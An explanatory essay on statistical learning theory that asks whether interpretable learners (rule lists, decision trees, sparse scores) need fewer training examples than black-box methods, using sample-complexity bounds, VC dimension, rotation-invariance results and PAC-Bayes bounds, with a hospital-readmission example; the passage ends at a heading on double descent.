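# Do interpretable learners need fewer examples than black-box methods?

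## What it means to need fewer examples

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program uses past cases with known answers to produce a rule for predicting the answers in new cases. How many past cases it needs depends partly on what kinds of rule it may produce.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. It has 200 patient records, each with a few dozen measurements from the day of discharge and a note of whether the patient returned. It could use a three-line rule list, short enough for a nurse to remember. Or it could use a boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each grown to correct the errors of the trees before it. Nobody can follow that sum by eye. The ensemble can express far more patterns than the rule list, perhaps including the true one, but also far more that hold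 among these 200 patients by accident.

The ensemble is a black-box method, and the rule-list program is an interpretable learner. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses "black box" for both formulas too complicated for a human to understand and formulas that their owners keep secret. Only complexity matters for the question of how much data a learner needs.

### Risk and empirical risk

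Each record is a training example (x, y), where x is the measurements and y is the label, here "returned" or "did not return". The learner is the procedure that turns a set of examples into a predictor, and its hypothesis class is the set of all predictors it could produce. For the hospital's rule-list program, this class contains every list of up to three rules that can be built from the recorded measurements.

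The risk of a hypothesis h is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same population, R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]. The hospital cannot compute this because it would need data on patients it has not yet seen. It can compute the empirical risk, the share of the 200 records that h mislabels. A learner that returns the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk performs empirical risk minimisation. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) uses this model of learning to study what is lost by requiring interpretability.

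The empirical risk of a hypothesis fixed before seeing the data is correct on average. A rule with a risk of 20% will err on about 40 of the 200 records, usually give or take about six. As Dziugaite and colleagues point out, this guarantee no longer holds once the choice of hypothesis depends on the same records. Picking the best performer out of many favours hypotheses that did well by luck, and the more candidates there are, the further the luckiest one's empirical risk tends to fall below its true risk.

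A learner's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability. The definition includes a probability because any sample can be unrepresentative. For example, 200 patient records might by chance include hardly any patients over eighty.

### Rule lists, trees and scores

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, read from the top, in which the first condition that holds decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a real one. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and "priors" are earlier offences:

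```
if aged 18 to 20 and male               -> yes
otherwise, if aged 21 to 23, 2-3 priors -> yes
otherwise, if more than 3 priors        -> yes
otherwise                               -> no
```

On data from Broward County, Florida, their rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool.

A decision tree asks a question at each branching point and makes a prediction at each end point, or leaf. The hospital might end up with this invented one:

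```
two or more admissions last year?
    yes: lives alone?   yes -> returns   no -> does not
    no:  over 80?       yes -> returns   no -> does not
```

A rule list is a decision tree that branches on one side only, and writing out the path to each leaf as a rule turns a tree into a rule list. But there are many more trees than rule lists at any given depth, as Angelino and colleagues note, so a tree learner has more hypotheses to choose from.

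A sparse linear score adds up points for a handful of features and compares the total with a threshold. It is sparse because most of the available features get no points at all. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
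| Female | −6 |

Patients who score above 1 go to the clinic for testing. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she is tested. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and would not be tested.

Researchers have no agreed definition of an interpretable model. They do broadly agree, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), that rules, scores and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. So in practice, an interpretable learner has a limit on the number of rules, leaves or non-zero points it can use, which shrinks its hypothesis class.

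### Three sources of error

Let h\* be the hypothesis in the class with the lowest risk, h₁ the one with the lowest empirical risk on the sample, and h₂ the one that the program actually returns. These can be three different hypotheses, and the risk of the last one splits as follows:

R(h₂) = R(h\*) + [R(h₁) − R(h\*)] + [R(h₂) − R(h₁)]

R(h\*) is the approximation error, the error of the best hypothesis in the class. More data cannot reduce it. If return to hospital depends on a complex interaction among ten measurements, no three-line list will capture it, whether the hospital has 200 records or two million. Researchers disagree about how large this error is for readable models. Vidal and Ferry judge that single trees, even well-optimised ones, rarely compete with ensembles on complex tasks, while Rudin and colleagues hold that fully optimised trees match ensembles or neural networks on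 many problems. Both claims can be true if they concern different problems.

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from choosing based on a finite sample. It shrinks with more examples and tends to grow with the size of the class.

The second bracket is the optimisation error, the error that comes from failing to find the hypothesis that fits the sample best. Rudin and colleagues give an example from Monk 2, a classic test problem. CART, a standard program that grows a tree one best split at a time, produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 75.7% of the training examples correctly. A program that searches for the best trade-off between accuracy and size found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 81.1% correctly. CART's tree was therefore at least five percentage points less accurate on the training data than the best tree with up to 16 leaves. It also did worse on test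 data (69.4% against 73.2% for the smaller tree).

In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term to an older split into approximation and estimation. They measure approximation error relative to the best possible predictor of any kind, so this error excludes unpredictable noise. The definition above, like that of Dziugaite and colleagues, includes the noise. The same three-part split is still used for neural networks, for example in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which calls the estimation term statistical error.

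An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the rule list has an approximation error of 15%, the boosted ensemble has one of 8%, and both have an optimisation error of one percentage point. Suppose also that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples n, as in the standard worst-case bounds, and equals 60/√n percentage points for the rule list and 190/√n for the ensemble.

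| Training examples | Rule list: approximation + estimation + optimisation | Boosted ensemble: approximation + estimation + optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 + 6.0 + 1 = 22.0% | 8 + 19.0 + 1 = 28.0% |
| 200 | 15 + 4.2 + 1 = 20.2% | 8 + 13.4 + 1 = 22.4% |
| 1,000 | 15 + 1.9 + 1 = 17.9% | 8 + 6.0 + 1 = 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 15 + 0.6 + 1 = 16.6% | 8 + 1.9 + 1 = 10.9% |

The rule list performs better than the ensemble at 100 examples and much worse at 10,000. The two perform equally well at about 345, so a hospital with 200 records would do better with the rule list, though only by two points. But if a poor search raised the rule list's optimisation error from one point to seven, the rule list would only match the ensemble at 100 examples and would do worse with any more than that.

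### Learning curves and two fair comparisons

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. Strictly, it shows the average error over many samples of each size, because any one sample may be unusual. To estimate it, researchers train on random subsets of a dataset, test on held-out records, and repeat. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) did this 25 times per point for 28 learners on 265 datasets, starting at 16 examples and raising the size by about 9% at each step.

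Real curves are less regular than the ones in the table. About 14% of those that Yan and colleagues measured either got significantly worse at some point as data grew or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. These problems were mostly confined to particular learners. They appeared in 1.5% of cases for single trees and 1.9% for gradient boosting, against 28% for a basic neural network, and putting the features on a common scale largely fixed the network. The team ran every learner on default settings, but the best settings can change a great deal with sample size. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, advise tuning again at every size, because a flexible learner with settings chosen for 10,000 examples may look needlessly bad at 100.

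We can compare two learners fairly by fixing the number of examples and comparing their errors, or by fixing an error and comparing the number of examples each needs to reach it. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, define the second measure as the smallest number of examples, n, at which the expected loss falls to a chosen tolerance ε. This measure matches "needs fewer examples" more directly, but the answer depends on ε. With the invented numbers above, the rule list needs 225 examples to reach an error of 20%, and the ensemble needs about 300. To reach 18%, the rule list needs 900 and the ensemble about 450. The rule list never reaches 15%, while the ensemble does with roughly 1,000.

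Most benchmarks report one accuracy figure on one dataset at its full size. That figure is only one point on the learning curve, so it does not measure sample efficiency. On a benchmark with 10,000 records, the ensemble would score nearly six points higher, and a hospital relying on that result would make the wrong choice. Two learners that tie at 10,000 records may also differ widely in accuracy at 100. Averaging accuracy over the whole curve does not help much either, since two curves that cross can have the same average.

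The learning curves of different methods often cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression (a linear model) with decision trees on 36 datasets, where the curves crossed on 15. On those 15, logistic regression did better with small samples and the trees did better with large ones. Some other studies found no crossings, but in at least one of them the datasets may have been too small for a crossing to appear.

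Whitney and colleagues show that the ranking of inputs can change with the number of labelled examples. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from three kinds of input: raw pixels, a compressed code that another network had learned from the digit images, and features from a network trained to classify photographs. The compressed code gave the lowest loss of the three with 60 labelled digits but the highest with 31,936.

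### Readable and small are different things

In the comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, the trees were the flexible learner and needed more data. A tree is readable in principle, but one that is ten splits deep can have 1,024 leaves, more than anyone would read. A short model can also be unclear. Rudin and colleagues contrast the points 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6 with 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. Both scores have five terms, but only the first is easy to work out mentally. They add that simplifying a model further does not always make it easier to understand, because people distrust very simple accounts of complicated matters.

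A separate problem is that the features may themselves have taken many examples to learn. The rule "if the scan shows a nodule, refer the patient" is one line long, but if a neural network decides whether the scan shows a nodule, the rule depends on all the scans used to train that network. In the digit experiment, the learner needed 31,936 labelled digits to bring the loss down to 0.1 when it worked from raw pixels, and 3,395 when it worked from features learned on photographs. The smaller figure leaves out the photographs. Whether to include them depends partly on what is being counted. For anyone who already has the features, 3,395 is the figure that matters, but it is far too low as a measure of the data needed to build the whole system.

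Researchers disagree about when, if ever, an interpretable learner needs fewer examples. Some argue that restricting the hypothesis class reduces the number needed, because a smaller class contains fewer hypotheses that fit the data by luck. Short rules and small trees should then do best when data are scarce. Others argue that flexible learners need no more examples, because a boosted ensemble or a neural network already favours simple patterns, and the size of its hypothesis class is a poor guide to how much data it needs. A third group argues that a learner needs fewer examples only when its assumptions match the target, and that interpretability helps only where it happens to bring such a match.

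## The view that small hypothesis classes need fewer examples

The case for small hypothesis classes rests on a short proof from the 1980s. It gives the number of examples after which a bad hypothesis is unlikely to fit them all by luck.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose for now that at least one rule list in the hospital's class labels every patient correctly. The program returns the first list it finds that is consistent with the training records, meaning that the list makes no errors on them. The hospital wants this list to have a risk of at most ε and accepts a probability δ that the risk is higher.

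A single list with a risk above ε labels a randomly chosen patient correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Because the patients are independent, it labels all n correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With ε = 0.05, for example, such a list has less than a 0.7% chance of being consistent with 100 records.

But the program picks its list after seeing the records, so the hospital needs to know the chance that any bad list in the class is consistent. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the class H has |H| members, at most |H| of them are bad, and the chance that any bad one is consistent is at most |H|e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the hospital needs

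n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many records, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every consistent list in the class has a risk of at most ε. The bound therefore holds whichever consistent list the program returns. It also holds however common each kind of patient is, as long as the training records and the new patients come from the same population.

*Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) showed that any fast procedure for finding a nearly shortest consistent hypothesis is also a successful learner. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) repeated that paper's proof of the bound and applied it to rule lists, which Rivest called decision lists.

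### How many examples small classes need

Let ε and δ both be 0.05, and let each record have 50 yes-or-no features. Each rule tests whether one feature is present or absent and predicts one of two labels, so there are 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 possible rules. A list of three such rules plus a default prediction has at most 200³ × 2 = 16 million versions. Since ln(16 million) is 16.6 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, the hospital needs (16.6 + 3.0)/0.05 = 392 examples.

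A full tree of depth three has seven splits, each on one of the 50 features, and eight leaves, each with one of two possible labels. That makes 50⁷ × 2⁸ trees, about 12 million times the number of lists, but the bound rises only to 719 examples.

| Hypothesis class | Examples with 50 features | Examples with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| List of three one-condition rules | 392 | 434 |
| Full tree of depth three | 719 | 816 |
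| List of one-condition rules, any length | about 9,500 | about 21,700 |
| Majority vote of 300 depth-three trees | about 198,000 | about 227,000 |

The calculated number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the class size, so the number of choices in a hypothesis matters much more than the number of options for each choice. For the three-rule list, doubling the number of features would add 42 examples, while adding a fourth rule would add 106.

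The third row matters because of how programs find rule lists. Rivest gave a fast procedure that looks for a condition whose matching records all have the same label, adds the corresponding rule to the list, discards those records and repeats the search on the rest. It always finds a consistent list if there is one, but not necessarily a short one (finding the shortest is computationally hard). A hospital that used this procedure would have to count every list the procedure might have returned. Even if the returned list had only three rules, the plain bound would require about 9,500 examples, not 392.

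### Short descriptions and few relevant features

We can also measure the size of a class in bits. Identifying one of the 16 million three-rule lists takes 24 bits, so a list that reproduces the labels of 392 patients compresses 392 bits into 24. With ε = 0.05, each additional bit of description adds about 14 examples to the bound.

Kearns and Vazirani (1994) build their account of learning on this idea in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*. Their "Occam algorithm" always finds a consistent hypothesis that is much shorter than the data. Its length may grow with the number of examples m, but no faster than m^β for some β below 1. They prove that any such algorithm learns, and that the number of examples it needs grows without limit as β approaches 1. At β = 1, the hypothesis could be a table of all the training records, which would fit them perfectly but make no predictions about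 other records.

Restricting the learner to small models lowers the bound most when there are many features and only a few matter. Suppose the hospital records 1,000 features and looks for a single conjunction, such as "lives alone and has diabetes and is not on insulin". Each feature can appear, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^1000 conjunctions, and the bound is about 22,000 examples. If the learner considers only conjunctions of up to three conditions, there are about 1.3 billion, and the bound falls to 481. The shortest consistent conjunction is hard to find, but Kearns and Vazirani describe a quick method that finds a fairly short one, and the number of examples it needs still grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

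The bound does not depend on whether anyone can read the hypotheses. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, points out that the proof relies on there being few short rules, not on their simplicity. To show this, he numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form m^(m^m) for a prime m up to the sample size. These rules are mostly enormous and unreadable, but there are so few of them that the same proof applies. Likewise, if the hospital fixed 16 million neural networks with random weights before it saw any records, it would get the same bound of 392 examples as for the rule lists. However, one of the rule lists might plausibly be right, while hardly any of the random networks would fit even the training records. The guarantee covers only hypotheses that fit those records, so it is useless if none do.

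### Noisy labels

In practice, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no rule list labels everyone correctly. The program then performs empirical risk minimisation, and the hospital can only require the chosen list's risk to be within ε of the best list's.

The proof needs one change. For a single list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the empirical risk is off by more than ε/2 to at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Summing over the class as before, and requiring the total to be at most δ, gives

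n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ)

If every list's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its true risk, the list with the lowest empirical risk has a true risk within ε of the best list's. This is because its empirical risk understates its true risk by at most ε/2, and the best list's empirical risk overstates its true risk by at most ε/2.

For the three-rule list, this comes to about 16,200 examples, 41 times as many as before. More are needed because a single mistake no longer rules out a list when even good lists make mistakes. The program instead has to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 25%, and the precision of an estimated rate improves only with the square root of the sample size. The tree of depth three needs about 29,300 examples. The smaller class keeps roughly the same proportional advantage, but many hospitals have far fewer examples than either class needs.

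With the 200 records of the running example, the noisy bound guarantees only that the chosen list is within 45 percentage points of the best one, which is almost no guarantee. The actual estimation error is usually much smaller. The proof adds up the lists' chances of failure as if no two could fail on the same sample, but many of the 16 million lists make nearly the same predictions and tend to fail together. The bound must also hold for the least favourable possible population of patients.

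### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting hypotheses doesn't work when a feature is a number. "Returns if older than t" is a different rule for every value of t, so there are infinitely many rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different ways the rules can label a given set of patients.

A class shatters a set of patients if, for every possible way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set that it shatters. The age rule can label any one patient either way, by putting t below or above the patient's age. But no value of t labels the younger of two patients as returning and the older as not returning. The class of age rules is therefore infinite but has a VC dimension of only 1. A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|, because shattering m patients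 takes at least 2^m hypotheses, one for each labelling.

The VC dimension replaces ln|H| in the bounds, up to constants and sometimes an extra logarithm. *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* (Shafer, 2021) also gives a lower bound. To handle every target in a class, a learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to the class's VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, no single finite number of examples is enough for all the targets in the class.

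In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) proved that lists of up to k one-condition rules over d yes-or-no features have a VC dimension of at most k·log₂(2d) + 2 and at least k·log₂((d + k)/k), both rounded down. Three rules over 100 features therefore have a VC dimension between 15 and 24. An earlier result for rule lists of any length put the VC dimension equal to the number of available conditions, which would be 100 here. Limiting the list to three rules therefore cuts the VC dimension by at least three quarters. The lower bound also shows that counting the lists, as in the table above, gave a bound that was not very loose.

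Pellegrina and Vandin used the result to speed up the search for good rule lists. Their program draws a random sample of a large dataset, just big enough to satisfy the bound, and finds the best rule list on the sample. Across eight datasets, the difference in loss on the full data between this list and the best list overall was orders of magnitude smaller than the loss itself, and smaller than the theory guaranteed. They had enlarged six of the datasets by copying every record at least 100 times, so the other two, with 5 million and 11 million records, are the better test. For the largest, their formula at its loosest setting gives a sample size of about 4,900 records. This is good evidence that a few thousand examples can be enough to pick a near-optimal short list. The experiment did not include a black-box method trained on the same samples.

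### Why the bound does not settle the comparison

The table gives 392 examples for the three-rule list and about 198,000 for a vote of 300 trees. Both figures are upper bounds, meaning that this many examples are certain to be enough, so they don't show that the vote needs 500 times as many examples as the list. The vote may need far fewer than 198,000, for example because its training procedure almost never returns most of the hypotheses in its class. Bounds that give some hypotheses more weight than others in advance can be much smaller for such a learner.

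Shafer's lower bound does not close this gap either, because it concerns the hardest target in the class. A large ensemble needs many examples to learn the most complicated pattern it can express, but a rule-list learner would never learn that pattern because its approximation error would be too high. The comparison is fair only when both learners can express the target, as with a short rule list. To show that restricting the hypothesis class saves examples in that case, one would have to prove that the black-box method needs many examples even when the target is simple.

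Researchers have proved this for one broad family of learners, which includes many neural networks.

### Learners that ignore which way the axes point

Each patient can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. Rotating this space replaces the features with mixtures of them. For example, age and number of admissions can both be measured relative to the average and put on a common scale. A rotation of 45 degrees then turns them into (age + admissions)/√2 and (admissions − age)/√2. The rotation can be reversed, so no information is lost. But "older than average", which was a condition on one feature, is now a condition on two.

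A learner is rotation invariant if rotating the training records and the new patient's record in the same way leaves its prediction unchanged. An ordinary tree learner is not rotation invariant, because it splits on one feature at a time. On the rotated data it would need many splits to approximate "older than average".

Many neural networks have this property. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) proved this in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* for networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is fully connected, so each of its units receives every feature. Its starting weights are zero or come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, such as independent draws from one bell curve. Training uses plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

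The proof follows the weights through training:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the features by its weights and adds up the results. If we rotate both the record and the weights, this sum stays the same.
2. The rotated starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones, so we can imagine that the network on the rotated data started with them.
3. For each example, gradient descent changes a unit's weights by a multiple of the record itself, and the multiple depends only on the sums. On rotated data, the change is therefore the same as before, but rotated.
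4. The weights remain rotated copies of the original ones after every step, so the sums never change, and neither do the predictions.

The later layers see the data only through these sums, so the result holds for any number of layers above the first.

Because of this symmetry, the learner needs more examples when few features matter. Suppose the population of patients also looks the same from every direction. Then a rotation-invariant learner does equally well, on average, on a problem and on every rotated version of it. "Only age matters" is a rotated version of "only this particular mixture of all 1,000 features matters". The learner therefore cannot learn the first from fewer examples than the second, even though picking out one feature among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information and specifying a mixture takes 1,000 numbers.

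### L1 and L2 regularisation

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, used this idea to compare two versions of logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Practitioners penalise large weights to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares.

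A weight of 1 on a single feature gives a penalty of 1 under both L1 and L2. Replacing it with a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 features leaves the L1 penalty at 1 but reduces the L2 penalty to 0.01. L2 therefore favors small weights on many features, while L1 tends to set most weights to exactly zero, which makes the score sparse. The L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is also the squared length of the weight vector. Rotation doesn't change that length, so logistic regression is rotation invariant with L2 but not with L1.

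Ng proved that if some score using only a few features predicts well, L1 finds one nearly as good, and the number of examples it needs grows logarithmically with the number of features. He also proved that every rotation-invariant learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features on some noiseless problem with one relevant feature. His list of such learners includes standard neural networks, most support vector machines (which look for the widest gap between two classes) and any method that first replaces the features with their principal components.

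He tested this with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, of which either one or three mattered. As he added irrelevant features, the error under L1 stayed low, while the error under L2 quickly approached 50%, which is chance. The result was similar when every feature was informative but each mattered half as much as the one before. The data came from the logistic model itself, so the approximation error was as low as it could be. The difference between the two versions therefore came from how well each learned from a small sample.

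Warmuth and colleagues obtained exact figures for a more artificial problem. Each feature is 1 or −1, all the possible records are at right angles to each other, and the label is one of the features. Always predicting zero gives an average squared loss of 1. After k examples, any rotation-invariant learner has a loss of at least 1 − k/(d − 1), where d is the number of features. With 1,024 features and 100 examples, this bound is 0.90. A small network designed to favour sparse solutions has a loss of order log(d)/k, or about 0.07.

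### Noise keeps the gap open

One objection to these results is that they concern samples with fewer examples than features, while many datasets have far more examples than features. With clean labels and at least as many independent examples as features, even ordinary linear regression, which is rotation invariant, finds the one relevant feature exactly.

Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that noise changes this. In their problem the label is one feature plus random noise with variance σ², and the learner sees m examples for every feature. The error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is at least

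((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m)

They compared this with a learner that changes each weight roughly in proportion to its current size. With 1,024 features, noise as strong as the signal, and 100 examples per feature, the formula above gives a rotation-invariant learner an excess error of at least 0.0099. They prove that the other learner's excess error is at most about 0.0010, with 95% probability. These figures include all the constants, and they still differ by a factor of nearly ten with more than 100,000 examples.

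Their theorem assumes that the inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, which is not true of any real dataset, so they also tested the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An ordinary fully connected network and a version that favours sparse input weights both recognised 85% of the test pictures. They then doubled the number of pixels in each picture by adding pure noise. The sparse version still scored 85%, but the ordinary network fell to 71%, even after much longer training. This suggests that the effect does not depend on perfectly symmetrical inputs, though the test used only one dataset and the noise was artificial.

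The most recent result covers the usual case in classification, where the outcome is yes or no. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume that each patient has a true probability of returning, given by a logistic score in which s of the d features are relevant. If the learner were given these probabilities, slightly more than d examples would be enough to recover the score exactly. But it is given only whether each patient returned, and a patient with a 70% chance of returning may not return. This randomness has the same effect as added noise.

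Ghosh and colleagues prove that any rotation-invariant learner trained on n > d examples has an excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n, even if it stops training at the best possible moment. Excess risk here is the gap between the learner's logistic loss and the lowest achievable logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. A sparse learner can reduce the excess risk to order s·log(d)/n.

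Suppose d = 1,000, s = 5 and n = 10,000, and ignore constants. The rotation-invariant learner has an excess risk of 999/10,000, or about 0.1. The sparse learner has an excess risk of 5 × 6.9/10,000, or about 0.0035, which is 29 times lower. The rotation-invariant learner would need about 289,000 examples to match it.

The advantage is much smaller when there are fewer features. With d = 50 and s = 5, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.5, and the constants it omits could easily change that. Ghosh and colleagues ran experiments at this size, with 1,000 training examples, and the sparse learner reached a lower error. When they varied the number of features, the excess risk of both learners grew about as the theory predicts. A hospital with a few dozen measurements per patient should therefore expect a modest reduction in the number of examples it needs, while a hospital with thousands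 of genetic markers per patient should expect a large reduction if only a few of the markers matter.

The theory has two limitations. The lower bound requires independent, normally distributed features with equal variances. In experiments the gap persisted when the variances were unequal, but nobody has proved that it must. The upper bound for the sparse learner also contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, so the theorem does not strictly establish the rate of s·log(d)/n for very large samples. Other methods do reach this rate under standard conditions, and it is essentially the best achievable for sparse logistic regression.

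### The sparse learner is also a network

The sparse learner in the work of Ghosh and colleagues is a small neural network, rather than a rule list or a points score. Each weight w in the network is the product of two numbers, u and v. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u, so a weight moves slowly while it is small and faster as it grows. All the weights start near zero. The data push the weight of a relevant feature steadily in one direction, so it soon starts to grow quickly. Only chance patterns in the sample push the weight of an irrelevant feature, and they are too weak to move it far in the same time. If training stops at the right moment, the relevant features have large weights and the rest have weights near zero. If training continues for long enough, the network reaches the same solution as ordinary logistic regression, which also fits the noise.

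Ordinary logistic regression and the paired-weight network can both express all linear scores and nothing else, so they have the same hypothesis class and the same VC dimension. Yet the paired-weight network needs far fewer examples when the target is sparse. This difference comes from the learner's inductive bias, in this case the order in which training reaches the hypotheses, and not from the size of the class.

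Paired weights do not make a model readable either. In the clothing test, they fed into two hidden layers of 256 units each, and the resulting model ignored the noise pixels even though nobody could follow it by eye.

The lower bounds also do not cover several common black-box methods. Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, adjust the step size separately for each weight, so in their usual form they are not rotation invariant. This does not necessarily help them, since Warmuth and colleagues found that both tend to learn the noise before the signal in simple linear problems. Boosted ensembles are a more important omission for tables of patient records. Each tree in the ensemble splits on one feature at a time, as a single readable tree does, so the ensemble is not rotation invariant and can ignore an irrelevant column in the same way. A hospital therefore cannot use these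 theorems to choose between a rule list and a boosted ensemble.

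## The view that flexible learners need no more

The paired-weight network could express every linear score, yet it learned sparse ones from few examples. Some researchers think good learners in general work this way. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that a learner should have a very large hypothesis class and a preference for its simpler members. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and contrasts it with a restriction bias, which removes hypotheses from the class. Wilson considers restriction unnecessary and "arguably undesirable", since it may remove the hypothesis that describes the data best.

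### Penalties instead of limits

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵. The learner chooses the coefficients w_j to minimise the fitting error plus a penalty, the sum of γ^j·w_j² over all powers j, where γ is greater than 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the penalty, while the same coefficient on x¹⁵ adds 32,768. When the data lie on a straight line, the learner returns something very close to a line, because the higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. When many points follow a complicated curve, the learner uses the higher powers because they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty.

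Wilson compared this penalised polynomial with a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both others at every sample size.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, combined two image-recognition networks, a small one that does better on small datasets and a large one that does better on large datasets. They averaged the networks' outputs and penalised the large network's share. The combination did well on both small and large datasets. So a penalty on complex hypotheses can replace a strict limit on them, at least when researchers design the penalty by hand and know which hypotheses should count as simple.

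Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average, if the average gives equal weight to every possible yes-or-no labelling of the data. This seems to rule out any all-purpose learner, but Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all of these labellings are random noise. There are 2^1000 ways to label 1,000 patients but fewer than 2^900 descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2^100 has a description that short. By contrast, when the team used trained networks to compress the labels of several real tables, most shrank to well below their original size.

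They also rearranged tables into small images, with one feature per pixel, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The team attributes this to a general preference for hypotheses with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis.

### A bound that depends on the returned hypothesis

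The finite-class bound treats all hypotheses alike, which is why the size of the class appears in it. A different version gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), called its prior weight. The weights must add up to at most 1, and the learner must fix them before seeing the data. The proof has three steps:

1. For a single hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by t or more to e^(−2nt²).
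2. We choose a different t for each hypothesis, so that this chance equals P(h)·δ. Solving for t gives √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].
3. The chance that any hypothesis at all exceeds its own t is at most the sum of P(h)·δ over the class, which is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis therefore satisfies

R(h) ≤ empirical risk of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The size of the class has disappeared, and the class may even be an infinite list. Only the prior weight of the returned hypothesis matters, however the learner came to choose it. If all the weights equal 1/|H|, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H| and the old bound returns. Researchers usually discuss this result together with PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend it to learners that pick their hypothesis at random from a distribution. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

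A common choice is to give a hypothesis with a b-bit description the weight P(h) = 2^(−b). A three-rule list takes 24 bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is again 16.6. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is √[(16.6 + 3.0)/2,000], or about 0.10.

Adding larger hypotheses to the class doesn't change this figure. The 16 million three-rule lists take about 95% of the total weight, and we can split the rest equally between all trees of depth three and all votes of 300 such trees.

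| Hypothesis returned | Gap if the class contains only this kind | Gap if it contains all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tree of depth three | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Vote of 300 trees | above 1, so no guarantee | above 1, so no guarantee |

A learner can also use the bound to choose the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical risk and gap. Let h\* be the three-rule list with the lowest risk. The chosen hypothesis has a sum no higher than that of h\*, so its risk is at most the empirical risk of h\* plus 0.10. Because h\* does not depend on the sample, its empirical risk exceeds its true risk by at most 0.04, with 95% probability. The learner's risk is therefore within 0.14 of the best list's, with at least 90% probability. The same argument gives the same guarantee for a learner restricted to three-rule lists.

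Including the ensembles in its class therefore does not weaken the guarantee for this ideal learner. But the programs that train boosted ensembles and neural networks do not minimise this sum, so whether they need more examples depends on whether they favour simple hypotheses in some other way.

### Double descent

Under an old rule of thumb, a model needs more examples than parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model with enough parameters to fit every training label exactly will supposedly fit the noise too and predict badly.

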